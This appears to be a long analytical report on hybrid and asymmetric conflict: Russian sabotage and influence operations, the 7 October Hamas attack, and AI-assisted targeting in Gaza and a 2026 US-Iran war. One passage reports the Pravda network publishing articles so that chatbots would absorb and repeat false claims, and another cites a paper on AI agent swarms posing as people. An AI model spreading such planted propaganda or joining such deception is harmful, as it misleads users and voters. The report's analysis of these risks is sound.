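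Russia and its supporters tried similar methods in eastern and southern Ukraine that spring. The attempts failed in Kharkiv and Odesa. In the Donbas, the industrial region on the Russian border, armed men seized public buildings in several towns, but Ukraine fought back and by August was close to defeating them. Russia then sent in regular army units. The war settled into a stalemate and had killed about 14,000 people by early 2022. Once Ukraine fought back, deniable methods were not enough, and Russia needed its conventional superiority to avoid defeat.

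### Sabotage by hired strangers

Russia's sabotage in Europe increased after its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The risk firm Dragonfly found that European governments had expelled about half of the Russian intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, according to *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026). Russian officers carried out 64 per cent of the recorded incidents before 2022 but fewer than one in ten since 2024. Hired locals and travellers carried out most of the rest. The expulsions thus pushed Russia towards a method that is harder to trace.

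The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, studied 172 of the people involved for *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026). About 95 per cent had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all took part at least partly for money. Recruiters find many of them on Telegram or TikTok. The recruiters may start them with a small job, such as photographing a building, and pay more as the tasks become more serious. One set of Russian-backed channels offered £100 for a video of vandalism at a mosque and £2,500 for burning a British police vehicle.

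Forty-four of the 172 had criminal records, and eleven were under 18. About half travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, most of them for a few hundred euros. Only 26 were clearly pro-Kremlin. These 26 tended to earn more because they were willing to attempt harder attacks. One of them, Dylan Earl, approached the Russians himself and led a group that burned down a London warehouse holding supplies for Ukraine. A British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison.

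Parcels let saboteurs attack without going near the target. In July 2024 firebombs hidden in packages ignited at courier depots in Leipzig, Birmingham and near Warsaw. Investigators think the one in Leipzig could have brought down a cargo plane if the flight had left on time. Lithuania and Poland charged at least 20 people over the plot, according to The Moscow Times (2026). In October 2025 Polish and Romanian authorities stopped a plan to burn down a Ukrainian courier's building in Bucharest with two parcels.

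The November 2025 attack on a Polish railway came closer to killing many people. Three Ukrainians blew up part of the line from Warsaw to Lublin, which carries supplies towards Ukraine, and a train narrowly missed the gap. The attackers had entered Poland to carry out the attack and left for Belarus immediately afterwards.

Damage to undersea cables is the hardest to attribute. Ships' anchors have cut several power and data cables in the Baltic since 2023, but anchors also cut cables by accident. Finland boarded the tanker *Eagle S* after it cut a power cable to Estonia on Christmas Day 2024. In October 2025, a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of the ship's officers, ruling that it had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside Finnish waters.

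Drones pose a similar problem, since a drone over an airport can stop flights whether its operator is a Russian agent or a careless hobbyist. The drone police found at Leipzig/Halle Airport on 4 August 2026 was easier to interpret because it carried explosives and was near a Ukrainian plane.

### Counting the incidents

Researchers use different rules to count attacks, so their totals vary widely. ICCT includes a case only if it can confidently attribute it to Russia, which is often not possible until a trial or the end of an investigation. Of the 41 cases in its latest update, 29 happened before the period the update was meant to cover. Germany alone recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but the police rarely identify the people responsible.

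Dragonfly counted 194 incidents "potentially linked" to Russia in the first eight months of 2026, 62 per cent more than a year earlier. Stray military drones from the war in Ukraine account for more than a third of these, and some may have crossed the border by mistake. ACLED's *Testing the waters* (2025) is much stricter, covering only incidents that caused both physical damage and significant disruption.

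Russian sabotage incidents in Europe rose by 16 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to figures published that November by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, and reported in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026). Arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 and attacks with explosive devices from 4 to 11. The 14 arson attacks were 16 per cent of all recorded incidents, which implies a total of about 90, including reconnaissance and intimidation. The same calculation gives about 100 for the year before. *Russian Sabotage Rose 16% in Europe. Aid to Ukraine Still Flows* (2026), published by Meanwhile in Ukraine, confirms that the total fell while sabotage rose.

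| Count | Period | Incidents | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT | February 2022 – February 2026 | 151 | Cases confidently attributed to Russia |
| IISS | October 2025 – September 2026 | About 90 | Russia-linked operations of every kind |
| Dragonfly | January – August 2026 | 194 | Incidents potentially linked to Russia |

The trend in 2025 depends heavily on which incidents are counted. According to RFE/RL, an August 2025 IISS study found that attacks on critical infrastructure had nearly quadrupled since 2023, but that sabotage had declined in 2025. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies counted only four acts of sabotage or attempted sabotage in the first half of that year. A 2025 Small Wars Journal article argued that European countermeasures explained at least part of the drop, but acknowledged that this was hard to prove. ICCT later found eight more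 cases from early 2025, and the new IISS data, which cover more kinds of activity, show 55 incidents between November 2024 and March 2025. The drop may have been real, but it was probably smaller than it looked at the time.

The counts differ less on where the attacks happen. Poland has the most cases in ICCT's data, and Poland and Germany accounted for more than half of the IISS incidents in the latest year. Both countries are essential to supplying Ukraine. Arrest rates vary widely. Poland made arrests in 16 of its 29 IISS cases. By Dragonfly's count, the three Baltic states made 89 arrests for 100 incidents, while Germany, France and Britain made 69 for 210.

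### Too small for a war

NATO's Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but the alliance has never defined when sabotage amounts to an armed attack. When three men bombed a Polish railway, it led to a criminal investigation, whereas a missile strike on the railway would have forced NATO to decide whether Article 5 applied.

Deniability mostly gives the attacker time. Germany took four weeks to publicly blame Russia for the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport, and by then the immediate alarm had passed. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that the drone's design, explosives and detonator matched other Russian operations, and that this and secret intelligence together proved Russia was responsible (Moulson, 2026, *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport*). Russia called the accusation far-fetched.

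Germany then closed the Russian consulate in Bonn, announced the closure of a Russian cultural centre in Berlin and proposed more sanctions. NATO and the EU promised "full solidarity", according to Ya Libnan's *Germany blames Russia for Leipzig airport drone attack, orders Russian consulate closed* (2026). The foreign minister said that Germany could react more strongly but that this was "not necessary at this point". Germany did not consider force even though it was sure who was responsible. The small scale of the attack must therefore matter more than its deniability, since no government would start a war with a nuclear power over a bomb that did not go off.

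Russia has limited control over that scale, however. It relies on amateurs who may not know what is in the packages they carry, and a fire in an empty warehouse can spread to an occupied building. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* calls the danger "escalation by dysfunction". The risk of a disaster also grows with each attack. If each of the 25 arson and bomb attacks in the latest IISS year had carried a 1 per cent chance of killing many people, the chance of at least one such attack would have been 22 per cent. The IISS warns that a disaster could bring calls for retaliation and divide European governments, according to CNN's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026).

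### What Europe has done in reply

European states have mostly responded with police work, guards and diplomatic penalties. Poland sent troops to protect its railways and closed the last Russian consulate in the country. In January 2025 NATO started Baltic Sentry, a naval mission to watch over undersea cables. It also has a unit that coordinates cable protection, according to the German think tank DGAP (2025). In November 2026 Estonia announced it would close all its border crossings with Russia after a suspected plot against a drone manufacturer.

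Police can also arrest the middlemen. In autumn 2026, an arson attack hit a Starlink satellite internet station near Warsaw. Poland blamed Russian intelligence, and Turkey later detained 85 members of a gang linked to the fire. But Russia can hire another gang, and the Russian officers who give the orders are usually in Russia, where European police can't arrest them.

Guarding a railway costs much more than paying someone to damage it because, as with roadside bombs in Iraq, the defender has to protect every target the attacker might choose. The IISS found no clear evidence that arrests, expulsions and consulate closures had deterred Moscow.

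Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, has proposed a different kind of penalty. He urged governments to give Ukraine more support "after every incident or hybrid attack", according to The Brussels Times' *NATO says it is ready to counter Russian hybrid attacks* (2026). Sabotage would then increase the aid that Russia wants to reduce. This could work without violence or proof good enough for a court. But Moscow would have to believe that the aid was extra, and Ukraine's supporters regularly announce new aid anyway. Two months later Rutte complained that allies still too often failed to hold Russia responsible, as Nieuws.nl's *Rutte* (2026) reported.

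So far sabotage has not led to a significant cut in military aid to Ukraine. It also has not stopped European defence spending from rising, by about 12 per cent in 2024 and again in 2025. The war and doubts about American protection are probably the main reasons for the increase.

### The 2016 election campaign

The best-studied case of Russian political warfare is the attempt to influence the 2016 American presidential election. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, ran thousands of social media accounts that posed as Americans. Its staff posted about race, guns and immigration, promoted Donald Trump and attacked Hillary Clinton. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's posts.

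That number is a poor measure of influence because it includes anyone whose feed contained a single post. Eady and colleagues (2023) measured exposure more carefully in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during 2016 and, with the users' permission, linked each person's answers to the accounts that person followed. They could then see which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed and whether that person's views changed.

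Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from the Russian accounts and changes in people's opinions, polarisation or votes. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Self-described strong Republicans saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents did.

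This does not rule out a small effect. Trump won the three decisive states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, about half a per cent of the votes cast there, and a survey of 1,500 people could not detect a shift that small. The better evidence against a large effect is that most of the posts reached people who were going to vote for Trump anyway.

The study also covers only posts on Twitter. Russian military intelligence separately stole emails from the Democratic Party and Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published them. American newspapers and television covered the emails for weeks, so this part of the operation reached far more undecided voters than the posts did. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much it affected the election result.

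Russia got a friendlier American president, whether or not it had helped to elect him, but it did not get friendlier policy. After the interference became public, Congress passed new sanctions in 2017 by 98 votes to 2 in the Senate and 419 to 3 in the House. But Americans spent years arguing about whether the election had been fair, which may have benefited Moscow considerably.

### Propaganda written by AI

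The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, and AI can now do most of their writing. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. In September 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite other sites' articles and give them a political slant. AI made the propaganda cheaper to produce, and the site published many more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones, but the experiment could not show how many people would have read the articles without being asked.

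Conversation appears to be more persuasive than articles. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), voters discussed an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. The chatbots in these experiments used models much weaker than current ones.

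However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, while a foreign government would first have to get voters into a conversation. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of AI agents could do this by joining online communities under thousands of false identities and making a fringe opinion look popular. The paper warns about what agents could do and does not measure the effect of an actual campaign on votes.

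Propagandists can also try to influence the chatbots that people already use. A Russian network of websites called Pravda published millions of articles in 2024 that hardly anyone read, apparently so that AI systems would pick them up. The monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found a rate of only 5 per cent, and concluded that chatbots cited the network mainly on obscure subjects where better sources were missing. The two tests used different questions, so both figures could be right, but the lower one suggests that ordinary users rarely see this propaganda.

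Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 was a recent test of these methods. Before the vote, a Russian-funded network paid people to post propaganda, and an undercover BBC reporter found that its organisers told recruits to write it with ChatGPT. Officials also accused Russia of large-scale vote buying. The pro-European governing party still kept its majority, with just over 50 per cent of the vote, even though Moldova is a small, poor country with many Russian speakers. Nobody knows how the party would have done without the interference.

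### Crimea and the larger aim

Crimea is the clearest success of these operations. Russia gained a peninsula of more than two million people and secured its naval base there, and it could withstand the resulting sanctions. But Russia's larger aim was to keep Ukraine under its influence and out of Western alliances, and taking Crimea made that harder.

Before 2014, fewer than one in five Ukrainians wanted to join NATO. By the end of that year, polls put the figure above 40 per cent, partly because pollsters could no longer survey Crimea and the occupied parts of the Donbas, where support had been lowest. Pro-Russian politicians had needed votes from those regions, and by taking Crimea, Russia removed many of its own supporters from Ukrainian elections. Yanukovych had won the presidency in 2010 by 3.5 percentage points, with more than three-quarters of Crimea's votes.

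Russia then spent eight years trying to control Ukraine through the war in the Donbas, cyberattacks, propaganda and friendly politicians. If these had worked, Russia would have had little reason to invade in February 2022. Ukraine used that time to rebuild its army with Western help. On the first day of the invasion, Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airfield outside Kyiv, apparently expecting the government to collapse as quickly as its authority in Crimea had. This time the Ukrainians opened fire at once, and within six weeks the Russians had withdrawn from the Kyiv region.

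## The Hamas attack through the Gaza border barrier in 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist group that had ruled Gaza since 2007, surprised Israel across one of the most closely watched borders in the world, where Israel had finished a new barrier less than two years earlier. Thousands of attackers entered southern Israel, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages (Michigan Public, 2025). Hamas could not have beaten the Israeli army in open battle. Russia had also used surprise to take Crimea in 2014, but its attempt to do the same at Hostomel in 2022 failed.

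### A barrier built to stop tunnels

During the 2014 war in Gaza, Hamas fighters used tunnels to attack Israeli troops. Israel responded by building a 65-kilometre barrier, which it completed in December 2021 after three and a half years. World Israel News' *Israel completes anti-tunnel border wall with Gaza* (2021) puts the cost at 3.5 billion shekels, or $1.1 billion. An underground wall with sensors blocks and detects digging, and a six-metre fence stands above it. *Israel completes ‘iron wall’ underground Gaza barrier* (2021) also lists hundreds of cameras, radar, a sea barrier and command rooms. Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024) adds that the barrier had remote-controlled machine guns, which in theory reduced the number of soldiers needed at the border.

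The barrier seems to have worked as Israel intended, since the attackers of 2023 did not tunnel under it. But a Hamas commander, Raad Saad, had responded to the underground wall by planning a mass invasion on the surface, according to the military inquiry summarised in Zitun's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. Insurgents in Iraq had similarly responded to jammers by going back to wired triggers.

Israeli commanders also trusted the barrier enough to move troops elsewhere. *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* (Jones and Pinfold, 2025) cites a count of 32 battalions in the West Bank and only two around Gaza on the eve of the attack.

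### Where Israel used AI

Young conscripts, mostly women, watched the border camera feeds and reported anything unusual. The studies of the attack do not describe an AI system that did this work or decided when to fire the guns, so the evidence does not support calling the barrier an "AI fence".

AI had a much larger role in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. The best account is a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald. One program, the Gospel, searched intercepted messages, satellite images and social media for the coordinates of tunnels and rocket launchers. It could pick out tiny changes in years of satellite photographs that suggested digging, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Another program, Lavender, scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military,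 said that analysts used to find about 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the software found 100 a day.

These were narrow AI tools, and they proposed targets much faster than people could, but it is doubtful that they were more accurate. One audit found that a language-processing program was less accurate than a human officer would have been, and another found that some systems missed important Arabic slang. The Post does not describe any tool for judging whether Hamas was about to invade.

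### How the attack avoided the surveillance

For years, Hamas appeared not to want a war. It sought ceasefires in public, stayed out of Israel's clashes with a smaller group, Islamic Jihad, in 2022 and 2023, and seemed to value the permits that let Gazans work in Israel. Israeli leaders concluded that it had too much to lose from a war. In a summary quoted in Michigan Public's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025), the Israeli military said that Hamas "systematically employed deception tactics that reinforced this perception." However, some of the restraint was accidental, because the COVID-19 pandemic took up Hamas's resources and delayed the invasion by about two years.

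Hamas's leaders also left little for eavesdroppers to intercept. CNN reported soon after the attack that a small group had planned it over wired telephones in the tunnels. Hamas did not go silent, since silence might have looked suspicious. Jones and Pinfold think its members probably used monitored lines to tell the Israelis what they expected to hear.

Israel made this easier by cutting back its eavesdropping. In 2021 Unit 8200 stopped monitoring Gaza at night and at weekends. It also stopped intercepting Hamas's handheld radios because it considered this a waste of effort. The attack came on 7 October, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, and the attackers carried such radios.

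The attack began at 6:29 a.m. Under cover of heavy rocket fire, Hamas struck the cameras, sensors and communications along the border. It had good intelligence on the sensors and quickly destroyed them or cut their power. Devices that share a power supply or a communications link can fail together.

Attackers then crossed in many places at once. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports the military's figures of about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the fence, with some attackers coming by sea or paraglider. In *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, Zitun reports that the army's Southern Command had expected at worst about 70 infiltrators in two places. The attack involved nearly 80 times as many people and 57 times as many crossing points.

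Hanauer and Connell estimate that even working sensors would have given only a few minutes' warning. That would have helped only if enough troops had been nearby and ready to respond. At the Paga outpost, where 18 soldiers died, the troops had never practised defending against a large assault, according to the military inquiry reported by Ben Kimon (2026) in *Paga troops never drilled for large-scale assault before 18 were killed*. The attackers killed the commanders there early, and air support was often ineffective. Israel needed hours to regain control along the fence and days to clear the area completely, according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians*.

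### Warnings that commanders did not believe

The Israeli military published its main inquiries in February 2025, and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, followed in March. That November, a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman published its review of 25 military inquiries.

Israeli intelligence had a copy of Hamas's plan, which it called Jericho Wall, and soldiers had watched Hamas rehearse parts of it. Yet one of the February inquiries concluded that nobody had "detected any sign of this event in advance", even at the lowest level. Turgeman's panel found that the surprise did not come from "a lack of information", as Lappin (2025) reported in *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*, and that the intelligence Israel had should have led to an alert. The two findings are compatible only if the first means that nobody knew the date.

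| When | What Israelis knew | How superiors interpreted it |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | An early version of the invasion plan | Unrealistic |
| 2022 | A 40-page version, close to what happened | Beyond Hamas's abilities |
| July 2023 | Elite Hamas battalions were practising twice a week to seize Israeli villages | "Imaginary" |
| Summer 2023 | Fighters were attacking models of border posts and a tank | Training to keep up skills and morale |
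| Before the attack | A source in Gaza warned of an attack soon after the Yom Kippur holiday | Unimportant unless other intelligence confirmed it |
| Night of 6–7 October | Dozens of Hamas members switched on Israeli SIM cards | Another exercise |

The analyst behind the July 2023 warning, a sergeant in Unit 8200, told senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack that this was "no longer a plan only on paper". In July 2022 the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division had already called a mass invasion the gravest threat facing Israel's defences. Herzi Halevi, who commanded the military on 7 October, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began.

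Israel failed both at sensing, which is collecting information, and at interpretation, which is drawing the right conclusions from it. Besides neglecting Hamas's radios, it had few human sources in Gaza, and in December 2021, the month it completed the barrier, it closed the unit that monitored Arabic social media. More listening might have revealed the date of the attack, but Israel already knew enough to put more troops on the border without it.

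The SIM cards show why better sensors might not have helped. The cards would have given the attackers more reliable phone connections inside Israel, but Hamas had also switched them on during exercises. Suppose they come on before every attack and also on one ordinary night in a hundred. When they come on, an analyst who started with a 1-in-10,000 chance of attack that night should raise the estimate to about 1 per cent, while one who took the plan seriously and started from 1 in 500 should raise it to about 17 per cent. If Hamas held more exercises, so that the cards came on one ordinary night in ten, the second analyst's estimate would be only about 2 per cent.

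If an attack might kill a thousand people, even a 1 per cent chance of it would justify waking the soldiers at the border. Israeli commanders underestimated the likelihood of an attack and expected a much smaller one. Doron Avital, a former special forces commander, told Lappin that the army had also neglected the dawn alert, an old routine in which soldiers at outposts are up and ready at first light. The routine does not depend on intelligence about the enemy.

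Almost nobody had taken the threat of a mass invasion seriously. According to Jones and Pinfold, the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television drama about undercover soldiers, had rejected a script in which Hamas stormed the fence as implausible.

### How much was AI to blame?

Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200's focus on AI was a significant reason for the surprise. By October 2023, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share a decade earlier, and the unit had cut Arabic specialists. Junior analysts could once take a warning straight to top commanders, but this became harder under the new system, and an experienced analyst who had uncovered the invasion plans could not get a meeting in time.

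Roni Numa, a retired general investigating how the military handled Jericho Wall, made a similar criticism in July 2026. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he was "very shocked" that serious people had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture.

However, Israel had made much the same mistake without AI in 1973, when its intelligence officers were so sure that Egypt and Syria would not attack that they explained away the preparations for war. AI is not among the six main causes that Turgeman's panel identified, though a flawed organisational culture is. The two commanders cited by the Post are anonymous, and the changes at Unit 8200 had pushed out several leaders considered resistant to AI, so some critics may have had a grudge. AI probably made it harder for doubters to be heard, but the belief that Hamas did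 not want a war was much more widespread than the use of the software.

Jones and Pinfold put more of the blame on politics. They argue that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu wanted to contain Hamas rather than remove it, partly because its rule in Gaza weakened the rival Palestinian Authority, and that intelligence officers deferred to this policy. Netanyahu denies having such a strategy. The military's inquiries cannot settle the question because they did not investigate politicians. In November 2026 the Israeli parliament passed the first reading of a bill to set up an independent state commission, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*.

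### After the first day

Hamas did terrible harm to Israel, but it had wanted to do much more. Its plan included reaching Ashkelon and Be'er Sheva. Israeli investigators concluded that by July 2023 it was hoping for a wider war, alongside Hezbollah and Iran, that would destroy Israel. Hamas captured neither city, and Hezbollah began firing rockets the day after the attack but did not invade.

The breach of the fence left Israel's air force intact. On 2 November 2023, the military announced that the Gospel, an AI targeting tool, had helped it to bomb 12,000 targets. This was an early large-scale use of AI-assisted targeting, which was used again in the 2026 war with Iran. The military's AI tools had not warned of the invasion, but they were well suited to targeting. How carefully the military used them is disputed. People familiar with the system told the Post that, at the start of the war,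 the military cut the human intelligence required to confirm one of Lavender's suggestions from two pieces to one, and that some soldiers skipped the check. The military says that an officer approves every recommendation and that the tools have reduced harm to civilians.

By 7 November 2026 the death toll in Gaza since the attack had reached 74,640, with 175,947 injured, according to WAFA's *Gaza death toll surges to 74,640, with 175,947 injured since October 2023* (2026). The dead amount to about one in thirty of Gaza's pre-war population. Gaza's health ministry counts fighters and civilians together, and Israel disputes its data. Israel also killed Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, and the two commanders who prepared the invasion with him, Mohammed Deif and Marwan Issa.

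Hamas exchanged hostages for thousands of Palestinian prisoners. But it is unlikely to surprise Israel in the same way again soon, because Israel has put more troops and tanks on the border, as Bob reported in *IDF Chief Zamir proposes sweeping reforms after October 7 failures*.

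## Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. They killed its supreme leader on the first day, flew over the country fairly freely and went on to sink most of its navy. Iran could not win a conventional war, so it attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. The strait is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf and is 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest. About a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas used to pass through it. In December 2026 the two sides were still fighting over who could use it.

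### Nine months of war

In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave four aims for the war: to destroy Iran's air force, destroy its navy, severely reduce its ability to launch missiles, and destroy the factories that made its missiles and drones. Michael Froman quotes the list in *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*. Rubio did not mention keeping the strait open, though it had been open until the war began.

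| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The US and Israel attack. Iran's Revolutionary Guards warn ships by radio not to enter the strait |
| 4 March | Iran declares the strait closed |
| 19 March | The US begins an air campaign to reopen it |
| 8 April | Pakistan mediates a two-week ceasefire, which the US later extends |
| 13 April | Talks in Islamabad have failed, and the US Navy blockades Iran's ports |
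| 4–5 May | The US tries escorting merchant ships out of the Gulf and pauses the effort after about a day |
| 17 June | President Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sign a memorandum to end the war and both blockades |
| 6–8 July | Iran hits several ships, and the truce collapses |
| 12–14 July | The US strikes dozens of targets near the strait and resumes its blockade |
| 5 September | The US attacks three Iranian oil tankers, and Iran fires missiles at two American warships |
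| October | Attacks on merchant ships reach 35, the most in any month |
| 2 November | The US strikes Qeshm Island, an Iranian naval base in the strait |
| 24 November | Iran orders the strait shut "further" while Qatar tries to revive the talks |
| 4 December | Iran says its seven conditions for reopening the strait are not negotiable |

Iran wanted to keep the strait open to some ships. In March it promised passage to ships from China, Russia, India, Iraq and Pakistan, and in May it set up an authority to license crossings. One ship's passage through the Iranian channel cost $2 million. The June truce broke down over Iran's claim to control the strait. Ten days after the truce was signed, an American-run maritime centre announced a wider route along the coast of Oman, and Iran attacked ships that used routes it had not approved.

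The American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates* of that date. Trump argued that it was choking Iran's economy so effectively that he didn't need a deal or more bombing. Iran's conditions include an end to sanctions and an American promise to stop attacking. Iran has also told Washington that normal shipping will not return until the blockade ends, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran warns vessels to coordinate passage in Hormuz to avoid mines*.

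### From data to target

American forces used AI from the first day, mainly through the Maven Smart System. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video, because there was more footage than people could watch. Palantir, an American data company, later built a much larger system around it. A target passes through this system roughly as follows.

1. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and older intelligence files on one map.
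2. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like something worth attacking, such as a missile launcher or a radar.
3. An analyst looks at a marked object and nominates it as a target, with the evidence attached.
4. The software suggests which aircraft or missile should attack it, given what is in range and available.
5. Officers check the proposal against the rules for strikes, and a commander approves or rejects it.
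6. After the strike, new images show whether it worked.

Software does most of the first, second and fourth steps, and people are supposed to make the decisions in the third and fifth. Most of the time Maven saves was previously spent moving information between offices. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven could do the targeting work with about 20 people, compared with some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

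It is less clear that Maven identifies objects more accurately than people do. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the same corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. The software has probably improved since then, but its clear advantage is speed, as it was for the Israeli programs that proposed targets in Gaza.

O'Connor (2026) reports in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Maven helped commanders work through their target list much faster, but it did not find a thousand targets in a day, since planners build up lists of fixed sites long before a war.

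The role of other AI systems is harder to describe. In June the Trump administration defended Elon Musk's data centre in a lawsuit by saying it had used his company's AI, Grok, to enable strikes on Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*).

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Reviewing each target for half an hour would have taken 500 hours of work, which would have required about 21 officers working around the clock. The American military could easily have supplied them. But an officer who can read the evidence in a file in half an hour might still not have time to find out whether it is wrong.

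### The school at Minab

One of the strikes on 28 February hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to O'Connor's article. American officials have confirmed to several news organisations that the United States was involved. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late November.

Press reports attribute the strike on the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. They do not establish whether software proposed the school as a target or passed on an earlier human mistake. In either case, someone approved the strike. If an old file lists a building as military and nobody looks for newer evidence, a strike can hit a school even when every later step works as designed.

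Militaries made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such disasters often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing procedures can make the same errors faster. He worries more about whether anyone checks the result afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision.

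The number of targets also matters. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, an army that hits 1,000 makes ten mistakes, and one that hits 13,000 makes 130. A force that strikes ten times as fast must cut its error rate by 90 per cent to avoid making more mistakes per day. *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published by the Washington Institute, a think tank, argues that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations.

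### Running out of targets

By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking ships, and October was the worst month of the war for shipping.

Target lists mostly contain things that stay where they are, such as airfields, factories, headquarters and large warships. American forces had hit over 5,000 locations in the first ten days, according to Naval Technology. But the forces Iran needed to threaten shipping were small and easy to move. A missile on a truck, a speedboat in a fishing harbour or a few men with a drone may not be on any list until they attack, and then they move.

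Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems are built to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Trump could not have learned from any targeting program how many destroyed launchers would persuade Iran to reopen the strait. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the war as another failure of strategic air power, with or without AI.

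That is a fair judgement of the bombing as a way to make Iran give in, but the bombing did have military effects. Iran would presumably have fired far more missiles if the attackers had not destroyed so many launchers. The AI helped with that and worked about as well as anyone could have expected, but the task did not decide the war.

### How a few hits keep a strait closed

The US Navy is very good at shooting down missiles and sinking boats. But to reopen a strait to trade, it has to persuade shipowners, insurers and crews that the crossing is safe enough, because they can all refuse to take part.

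Iran's weapons were cheap and spread out. It had missile sites along its coast, at least 500 small attack boats by common estimates, aerial drones, remote-controlled boats full of explosives, and mines. In March US forces destroyed 16 minelaying vessels. The Nation Thailand's *US destroys Iranian naval and mine-laying vessels near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that Iran still had others, along with explosive boats and missile sites on shore. A subsonic cruise missile crosses the narrowest part of the strait in about two minutes, too little time for a merchant ship's crew to respond effectively.

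The arithmetic resembles that of North Korea's launchers. If Iran makes n attacks and the defenders stop each one with probability q, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − qⁿ.

If Iran made 20 attacks a week, defences that stopped 95 per cent of them would still let at least one through in about two weeks out of three. If the defences stopped 99 per cent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 18 per cent in a week and 55 per cent over a month of 80 attacks. A navy could reasonably consider either rate a success, but shipowners may still keep their ships at home if they see a burning tanker on the news every month.

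Maritime authorities counted 17 attacks on ships in the strait between 1 and 29 November, or about one for every 30 crossings on the lowest estimate of traffic and one for every 80 on a higher estimate. At those rates, a tanker that made 24 crossings a year would have roughly a 26 to 56 per cent chance of being attacked at least once. Most ships that Iran hit survived with damage, but the attacks had killed at least 24 seafarers by early December.

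Insurers reacted before most ships came under fire. Cover against war damage normally cost 0.125 per cent of a ship's value for each crossing, or $125,000 for a tanker worth $100 million. It rose to between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent in the days before the war, and by 9 March rates had risen to four to six times their level of a week earlier. From 5 March some liability insurers withdrew cover entirely. Tanker traffic had fallen almost to zero, although the strait was still legally open.

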